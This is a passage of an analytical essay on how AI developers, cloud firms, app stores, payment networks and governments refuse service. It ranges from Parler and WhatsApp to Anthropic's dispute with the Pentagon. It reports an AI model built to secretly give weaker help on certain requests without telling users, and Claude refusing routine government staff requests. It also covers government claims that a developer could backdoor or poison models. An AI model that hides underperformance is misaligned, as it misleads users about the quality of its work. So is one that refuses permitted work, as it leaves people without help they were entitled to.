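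Developers therefore face less legal risk if they each decide separately to refuse a kind of request than if they promise each other to refuse it. The law gives users little protection against refusals that coincide without such a promise, and the sources of similarity Klyman describes suggest that these refusals are common.

### What developers say about the cost of refusing

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that refusing can do harm. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice. It also wrote that all copies of a model have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and a consistent mistake adds up. A model that misjudges a question may turn away everyone who asks something similar, not just one person as a pharmacist would by misjudging a customer. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to tell users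 what it won't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. This is less than the referral Brock expects of pharmacists, but it is enough for most people who can reach another assistant.

OpenAI also addresses scale. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, it asks them to assume that users mean well and to avoid lecturing them. In the 2025 edition, it also warned that avoiding topics could shut some viewpoints out of public life if repeated often enough. This is close to Creel and Hellman's worry, but OpenAI was writing about its own models, not about what happens when its rivals also refuse.

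Anthropic fell short of its own standard when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model was to detect requests aimed at developing leading AI models and make its help less effective without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The programmer Simon Willison recorded its promise that flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the restrictions were meant to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's lead in chips and the software that runs on them. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

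A user can go to a competitor after an open refusal, but if an assistant hides its refusal by deliberately doing poor work, he may take that work for the best available and not look elsewhere. A hidden refusal can therefore do serious harm even in a market with plenty of competition.

### A rule against cruelty to Claude

Since 12 November 2026 Anthropic's usage policy has barred "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Kimmins (2026) reports in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that the company intends the rule only for extreme cases, not for ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Claude enforces the rule mainly by ending the conversation, which it has been able to do since August 2025. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status.

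This is a standing refusal, announced about a month in advance, and Anthropic makes it for the model's possible benefit, not the user's own good. It is also conditional, since people must stop being cruel if they want to keep the service. On Wertheimer's view, that condition is a threat only if Anthropic owes its service to people who behave this way. Even railways, which had a duty to serve, could turn away drunk passengers. The condition is also easy to meet, since a user can stop being gratuitously cruel and still do every task he needs done.

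The rule is more worrying for people who never meant to be cruel because, as Kimmins notes, it isn't clear how Anthropic will tell cruelty from frustration. Someone who depends on Claude for work therefore also depends on how the company judges his temper, and Belo's experience suggests that an appeal may be slow or difficult.

### The complaint from the Heartland Institute

In *Claude shows the future*, a column for the conservative site Blaze Media, Donald Kendal (2026) accused Anthropic of denying AI to people with unpopular views. Kendal works for the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science. Claude had declined one request, for help with Heartland's branding on a climate conference website, but had offered to help if it had misread the situation. Heartland kept its account, and the offer suggests that an explanation might have been enough to get Claude's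 help.

An Anthropic spokesperson told The Daily Signal that the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before each launch (*AI Claims Political Neutrality*). Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the company had also described instructions for Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to be able to present opposing views fairly. Neither statement explains why Claude turned down this request.

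If Claude declined because of Heartland's opinions, Heartland has a fair complaint even though it could have used another assistant, just as an unmarried woman has a fair complaint against a pharmacist who sells the pill only to married women. One refusal is weak evidence that Heartland's opinions were the reason, since the same model may accept the request on another day or with different wording. A better test would be to send the request many times, changing only the organisation's name.

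Kendal claims more broadly that refusing people AI tools on ideological grounds keeps them out of technologies that will define the future economy. That would be true only if the other assistants refused too, and ChatGPT, Gemini or a human designer could also do a website's branding.

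## Restrictions at each layer from cloud to app store

Someone who pays for an AI app deals with one company, but that company needs several others to agree to serve it. Suppose a start-up sells an app that writes erotic stories for adults, which is lawful in most democracies. The start-up rents a language model from a developer, and the model runs on a cloud company's computers. Customers download the app from a store and pay by card. If any of these firms objects to the stories, the start-up must replace that firm or stop offering the stories. People in the industry call this chain of firms, from the computer chips to the user, the AI stack.

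### What the firms forbid

AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud business, forbids customers in its acceptable use policy to "use, or facilitate or allow others to use" its services for purposes such as fraud, encouraging violence or sending spam. Because the rule covers allowing others, a developer that rents computers from AWS has to stop its own customers from doing these things, and they have to stop theirs. Erotic fiction isn't on the list, so AWS would probably not block the start-up.

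Model developers add their own rules. Google's ban on sexually explicit material made for gratification would stop the start-up from using Gemini. Anthropic's rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models would presumably also apply to readers who reach Claude through another company's app. Klyman explains that developers make such rules binding by writing them into their terms of service or, for many open-weight models, into the copyright licence. Developers also sell models through cloud companies and other distributors, under private contracts that often restrict use. Klyman found it unclear how far these contracts change the published policies, so outsiders can't be sure that a model bought through a cloud company comes with the same rules as one bought directly.

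A company's assistant can also reach people through another company's application. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) allows rival general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, only "where Meta is legally required to permit this use case".

Card networks rarely deal directly with shops. Mastercard's rules bind banks, the banks bind payment processors, and the processors bind the shops. One rule bars any transaction that, in Mastercard's sole discretion, "may damage the goodwill of the Corporation", so Mastercard decides whether that includes sales of erotic stories.

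Apple's guidelines bar pornographic apps from its store. Axios' *Google brings Parler back to Google Play Store* (2022) quotes a Google spokesperson saying that apps carrying users' own content must "implement robust moderation practices that prohibit objectionable content". If the start-up let readers share their stories, it would have to moderate what they post to stay in Google's store.

### Counting the routes

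A use is available if every firm on at least one route to the user permits it. Suppose there are three developers, two cloud companies and two app stores, every model runs on both clouds, and both stores could carry the app. Then there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 routes.

| Who refuses | Calculation | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 |
| One developer | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 |
| One app store | 3 × 2 × 1 | 6 |
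| One cloud company and one app store | 3 × 1 × 1 | 3 |
| Both app stores | 3 × 2 × 0 | 0 |

When both stores refuse, nobody can get the app, even though all three developers and both cloud companies would allow it. Closing the service takes three refusals by developers but only two by cloud companies or stores. A service is therefore easiest to close at the layer with the fewest firms. If a single payment company handled every sale, it could close the service alone.

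Suppose each of the seven firms refuses one use in ten, independently of the others. The three developers would then all refuse the same 0.1 per cent of uses, the two clouds would both refuse the same 1 per cent, and so would the two stores. About 2.1 per cent of uses would be unavailable, nearly all because of the clouds and stores. A fourth developer would lower this only to 2.0 per cent, so more competition between developers would make little difference.

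These figures are for someone who can use either store. An iPhone owner usually can't. WHYY's *Apple signals return of right-wing ‘free speech’ app Parler* noted that Apple's system accepts apps only from Apple's own store, though EU law has since made Apple allow other stores there. An iPhone owner therefore has six routes instead of 12, and Apple can close all of them. On the same assumptions, 11 per cent of uses are unavailable to her. So an app store can be dominant for an iPhone owner but not for an Android owner.

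If the start-up also offers its stories on a website, it can reach the public in three ways instead of two. That makes 18 routes, six of which remain if both app stores refuse. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer needs no cloud company, store or card network. This adds only one route, but it stays open if every other firm refuses.

Counting routes this way assumes that they are all equally good, although one may cost ten times as much as another or work badly. It also assumes that companies decide separately whether to refuse, although developers often share rules. One company may work at several layers. Google develops models, rents out computers and runs an app store. If Google were one of the firms at each layer in the example, its refusal would leave two of the 12 routes (2 × 1 × 1).

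### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a social network, not an AI product, with about 15 million accounts, and it removed as few posts as it could. Within days, it lost access to both app stores and cloud hosting. Google and Apple dropped its app from their stores after Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. People who already had the app could still use it until AWS stopped hosting Parler on the night of 10 January, according to *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says* (O'Brien, 2021).

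Parler sued AWS. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) shows that the contract made Parler responsible for ensuring that its users' posts complied with AWS's policy. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. It argued that AWS had to give it 30 days to fix any breach. But another clause let AWS immediately suspend a customer in breach, and Judge Barbara Rothstein declined to order AWS to restore the service.

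AWS's stated motive was closest to integrity. It told Parler that the posts posed "a very real risk to public safety", a reason that combines unwillingness to take part with a wish to prevent violence. Liability is a weaker explanation, since American law largely protects hosting companies from lawsuits over users' posts. Parler alleged rivalry, claiming that AWS had acted to help Twitter. Rothstein found the evidence for this "dwindlingly slight", partly because AWS did not yet host Twitter's main feed. AWS may also have been protecting its reputation, since its policy at the time covered harm to it.

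Parler kept its web address through Epik, and five weeks later a smaller hosting company, SkySilk, put the site back online. It was very slow, took no new users and did not seem to work on phones, according to WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*. Counting only whether Parler had a host before and afterwards would miss the outage and the poorer service. Android users could download the app from Parler's own website. Apple agreed to let the app back into its store in April 2021, and Google did so in September 2022, after Parler changed how it moderated posts.

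Unlike the pharmacist's flat refusal, the stores' refusals therefore came with a demand, and Parler gave in to it. When a firm refuses to serve a customer because of what some of the customer's users do, it usually refuses only on the condition that the customer hasn't refused those users in turn. Accounts of coercion that require a demand can apply to such a refusal. The moralised view would still require showing that the stores owed Parler a place.

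AWS revised its policy in July 2021. Its list of prohibited content no longer includes material that is "otherwise objectionable", a phrase that had let AWS object to almost anything. But AWS now says it may consider whether a customer has processes to find and remove prohibited material, which it had accused Parler of lacking.

### Card networks and game stores

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked card companies and PayPal to stop handling payments for online shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, soon adopted a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many games. A smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search, including those without these themes, while it reviewed them.

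Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had declined to talk to it directly. According to Valve, the processors had rejected its policy of selling any lawful game and had cited Mastercard's rule about goodwill. Both accounts could be true. If a network writes a vague rule and the processors below it interpret the rule cautiously, games can disappear from sale without the network deciding anything about them.

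The campaigners objected on moral grounds. The payment firms seem to have worried more about their reputations, and perhaps about liability, since in 2022 an American judge had allowed a claim against Visa over payments to the owner of Pornhub to go forward. That is a weaker basis for an exemption than the intensive-care doctor's, because a firm can fear bad publicity without thinking it is doing anything wrong.

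The pressure was strong because a shop that loses card payments loses them for everything it sells. Valve stood to lose sales of football and farming games if it kept selling the disputed games. A processor that cuts off the whole shop resembles the pharmacist who would refuse insulin to anyone who bought emergency contraception elsewhere. Declining only the disputed sales would put much less pressure on the shop, though the processor might be unable to identify them.

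Within about a week, itch.io was again listing free adult games, which require no payment processing, and it began looking for processors that would accept the paid ones. This helped players more than it helped developers who made a living from the games.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf sold a coding tool that many of its customers used with Claude. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for long-term customers.

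Anthropic's motive was mainly rivalry. It did not suggest that Windsurf's users were doing anything wrong, and the shortage explains its need to ration Claude better than its choice of Windsurf as the customer to cut off. Klyman found that many developers have terms meant to keep competitors from using their models, so Anthropic was not unusual in wanting to avoid supplying a competitor.

Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that ran Claude, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. These options were worse for customers, who had to pay separately or change models, but the product survived. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, Cognition bought the company instead, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article credited to ChatGPT-6,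 points out that the cut could make the product worse for users because of a sale that had not yet happened.

On Pettit's account, Windsurf was in Anthropic's power even while Anthropic supplied everything it ordered. Windsurf was less exposed than a customer of a sole supplier, since other models could do much of the same work. A start-up that builds on one model can reduce the risk by keeping a second model ready, though it then has to test everything on both.

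### WhatsApp and rival assistants

Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT and several smaller assistants inside WhatsApp through an interface that Meta provides for businesses. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose assistants from that interface starting on 15 January. Meta's own assistant remained available in WhatsApp. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* quotes the new terms, which also forbade providers to use the interface "indirectly", so they could not avoid the ban by going through a middleman.

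On 24 December 2025, before the ban took full effect, Italy's competition regulator ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the European Commission considered equivalent to a ban. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest.

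Meta said it had designed the interface for companies to talk to their customers, not to distribute assistants (Digital Watch, *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*). It also cited technical strain and claimed that rivals did not need WhatsApp, but the Commission rejected both arguments (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said that Meta seemed to expect to use WhatsApp's reach to favour its own assistant and shut out rivals. Meta called the Commission's interim order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal, complaining that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

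The Commission's findings are provisional, but rivalry is the most likely motive. If Meta had thought it wrong to put chatbots among people's private messages, it would presumably have removed its own too. The same test applies to other refusals, because a provider that keeps doing what it stops others from doing is probably not acting from conscience.

People who had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp could still open its own app or website, so OpenAI lost only one of several ways to reach them. Exclusion hurts a small, little-known assistant more, because WhatsApp already has about three billion users and a new app has to attract its own. The Commission's objection that Meta had closed infrastructure previously open to others resembles the reasoning in *Android Auto*.

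The orders helped only where regulators had power to act. Rival assistants can now use the interface free of charge in the EU, three neighbouring countries and Türkiye, and for a fee in Brazil. Elsewhere Meta still bars them, so a WhatsApp user in India has fewer assistants to choose from than one in Italy.

### Whether deeper layers should be more neutral

Many people think that the firms furthest from the user should be the slowest to refuse service. One reason is that these firms can usually only cut off a customer entirely. Parler could delete a single threatening post, but AWS took down every post on the site, including millions that broke nobody's rules. Another reason is that users don't choose these firms and have no account with them through which to complain. There also tend to be fewer of these firms, although app stores are close to the user and there are few of them too.

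Bhagwat (2022), in *Why Social Media Platforms Are Not Common Carriers*, argues that indifference to what it carries distinguishes a communications carrier. He cites an American regulator's 1966 definition, under which choosing the message is the "sole responsibility or prerogative of the customer". In his view, social networks don't fit this definition. A company that only rents out computers comes closer, though AWS's policy shows that AWS isn't wholly indifferent either. SkySilk's chief executive took a similar position when he agreed to host Parler, saying that the company did not condone hate but supported "the right to private judgment" (Turton (2021), in *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*).

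*Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper* (Sine, 2026) recommends building neutrality into the technology. The internet's system of web addresses lets browsers find any site without going through a dominant company, and Sine wants a similar open directory for AI agents. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and could gain from such a directory. An open directory still depends on the companies that register names in it. In 2017, GoDaddy told the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, to move its address to another provider.

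But a firm deep in the stack can be complicit too. AWS's machines stored every threat on Parler and delivered it to readers, and by January 2021 AWS had seen many of them. Judge Rothstein rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host "the kind of abusive, violent content at issue" (*Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*). Complicity depends on how much a firm knows and how much its help contributes, and depth is only a rough guide to either. A cloud company that has read complaints about a customer knows something about how its service is being used, whereas an electricity company knows almost nothing about what its customers do with the power.

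The two sides are hard to reconcile because both get stronger when fewer companies provide a layer. If fifty companies would host a site, one company's refusal does little harm, but its help also contributes little, since another company would host the site anyway. If only one company can host the site, its refusal shuts the site down and its help keeps it running. Medical workers who object to a treatment face the same difficulty when they are asked to refer patients.

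A neutrality requirement is easier to defend when a provider refuses service for commercial reasons than when it refuses on grounds of conscience. Requiring Meta to carry rival assistants costs it money but does not make it take part in anything it believes is wrong. The same goes for a payment firm that fears only bad publicity. Requiring a cloud company to host calls for murder, however, would make its staff keep them online. A ban on excluding competitors at layers with few providers would therefore not override most claims of conscience. It would have covered the exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp but not the removal of Parler.

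A company deep in the stack that sincerely objects to a customer could still give it time to move. AWS gave Parler little more than a day, and Parler needed five weeks to find a new host. Thirty days' notice would have covered most of that time, but it would also have kept the threats online through the presidential inauguration on 20 January. A cloud company that merely dislikes a customer's erotic stories has no comparable reason to act quickly.

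## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the government, a customer far more powerful than Anthropic, retaliated in ways that no private customer could. Each side accused the other of coercion.

### The two uses and the ultimatum

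American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic has said that Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on the government's classified networks, and news reports in February 2026 described it as still the only one there.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead.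 Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The reliability argument is only partly one of conscience, because a manufacturer can decline to supply a product for a task it would do badly without thinking the task wrong, and a better model might remove the objection. The surveillance argument is closer to an integrity-based refusal. Anthropic also said that giving up its limits on these uses would contradict "our deeply held values" and erode its founding purpose, much as a Catholic hospital appeals to its mission.

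On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep other agencies and the Department's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February, Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

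The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

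### Each side's charge of coercion

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "STRONG-ARM the Department of War", and Hegseth said the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The administration presented Anthropic as a liberal-leaning company trying to dictate military policy, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

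Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, elaborated on this charge, saying that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Having to call a supplier during a military operation would be a serious form of dependence, even if the supplier always said yes. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the limits might never have blocked anything it wanted to do. On Pettit's account of domination, the Pentagon could still object to needing Anthropic's permission.

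But Anthropic had little power over the models it had already delivered. It could not see the Department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut one down, and it could enforce the two limits only through its contract. It had more power over future models, because it trains them and the Department would eventually need newer ones.

Anthropic set conditions, but they covered only what the Department did with Claude. The Department remained free to build autonomous weapons with other software. Anthropic was therefore more like a shop that declines to sell two products than the pharmacist who sends a customer to his pastor. It would have put much more pressure on the government by threatening to withdraw Claude from all military work unless the Department gave up autonomous weapons altogether. Instead, Amodei offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

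Hegseth's ultimatum fits Nozick's analysis of coercion better, because it announced penalties that would make refusing worse for Anthropic. Anthropic refused anyway, so this was at most attempted coercion. On Wertheimer's tests, the Department's declining to sign a new contract would not count as a threat, because it did not owe Anthropic one. Barring military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic would count, because Anthropic was entitled to trade with willing customers and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban. The formal designations are harder to classify on a moralised view, because the answer depends on whether Hegseth was entitled to make them.

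### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. There is no sign that Hegseth invoked it against Anthropic. If he had, he would have been trying to impose a duty to serve based on the government's need rather than on a licence Anthropic held or a promise it had made.

Such an order could have meant two things. If it only lifted the contractual limits on models the Department already had, Anthropic would have had to refrain from interfering. If it required Anthropic to train a model that would carry out tasks Claude refuses, Anthropic's staff would have had to do the work they objected to. The Act clearly suits a government that wants priority in buying something a company already sells. Using it to make a company build a different product would stretch it much further, and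 no court had to decide whether the Act allows that.

Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, thought the two threats undermined each other, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. A supplier can be both, and a buyer has the most reason to worry about an unreliable supplier when it depends on that supplier. But Lin's point is strong against the government's specific claim that Anthropic might sabotage its models, because a department that feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the company to keep supplying it.

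The government demanded some continued service from Anthropic even as it was excluding the company. Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep supplying the Department for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

### Why the two courts reached different results

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive review of one of them. On 27 August 2026 Lin set aside the designation made under an older procurement law and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and ruled that agencies could not carry out Trump's order. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

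| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether openly insisting on contract terms can qualify | No, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | Yes, if the supplier's restrictions could deny the product's function |
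| Whether the government punished speech | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Outcome | Set aside | Upheld |

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had the "backdoor" access that Michael's memorandum warned of. By the time of her ruling, the government had stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future model. She answered that the Department tests each new model and decides whether to install it. The government's remaining reason was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, and she thought this distrust was based on the company's public criticism.

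The D.C. Circuit majority could rule against Anthropic without suspecting it of sabotage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had sometimes blocked government users' requests. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, which suggests the refusals were more a nuisance than a threat. The majority's better point was that the Department would need new versions of Claude, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

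The majority also mentioned a dispute over a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned that use, and Michael said this raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use, and Lin found no action by Anthropic to stop it. The dispute is weak evidence of a plan to interfere, but a commander might reasonably prefer a supplier that does not question how its software is used.

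The courts disagreed in their free speech analysis about what caused the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, yet the Department awarded it a contract, tried to expand the relationship, and acted only after negotiations failed. This is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not cause the break. It doesn't explain why Hegseth went so far beyond ending the relationship, or why Michael wrote on 4 March, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin inferred that the Department could accept Anthropic's contracting position and was punishing its public stand.

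The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both results can stand for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

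### The right to stop buying

Nobody in either case claimed that the Department had to keep buying Claude. Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose its AI vendor, and her orders did not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts. If Anthropic may refuse to sell for certain purposes, the Department may refuse to buy on Anthropic's terms.

The Department can also reasonably care about what its contractors use, and if it distrusts Claude, it may refuse a targeting system built on the model. The majority accepted this reasoning when it allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Lin replied, in her own case, that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors and that the Department had not explained why those rules would be inadequate.

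Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went further, because it would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to plan its civilian sales. Since that use is not part of anything the military buys, banning it would have kept other customers away from Anthropic, much as a pharmacist keeps competitors away by buying the empty shop across the street. Under Zimmerman's prevention test, that is more than declining to deal.

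The formal designation under section 3252 was narrower than the announcement. The Justice Department told Lin's court that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. An official warning can still drive away customers whom the order leaves free to stay, since contractors may prefer to avoid the trouble of keeping that other work separate from their Pentagon work. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, and one partner replaced Claude in work for the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to weapons. After the D.C. Circuit ruled, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, as Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling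 Means For Gov't Contractors* reports.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this growth little weight because by then she had temporarily blocked the measures.

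### Who depended on whom

The Department was not owed the two uses under its existing terms for Claude, which had always excluded them. Anthropic also had no legal monopoly. Its security clearance took 18 months of vetting to obtain, which would slow a new competitor. But the government grants such clearances, so unlike the woman in the one-pharmacy town, it can help decide how many suppliers it has.

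If Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, the Department had reason to worry about losing it at short notice. The OpenAI deal shows how quickly it could find another willing supplier, but replacing software that people already use takes much longer than signing a contract. The 180-day removal period is a better guide to how long the dependence might last. A transition that long could be a serious burden for a department in the middle of military operations, but Anthropic had offered to help with the move and was not threatening to leave early.

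Other suppliers were willing to accept the Department's terms, so Anthropic's refusal left the decision with the government. The administration's complaint would be stronger if every capable developer refused the same two uses. Elected officials could not then buy something the law allowed, and a few companies would in effect be setting military policy. Anthropic could reply that Congress had never considered AI surveillance when it wrote the existing law, but that is a reason to ask Congress to change the law.

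Anthropic depended on the government in a different way. It could do without the Department as a customer, but it could not escape an American order to its other customers by moving its business to another country. Anderson's contrast between the penalties of a private association and those of a state fits this imbalance, since a private buyer could only have taken its business elsewhere.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, argued that the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. Under the majority's reading, she warned, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The replacement might not object to either use today, but it would know what could happen if it objected later. If every supplier gave in for that reason, their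 policies would match as closely as those of six refusing pharmacies, and the Department could wrongly conclude that the suppliers agreed with it when they were afraid to object.
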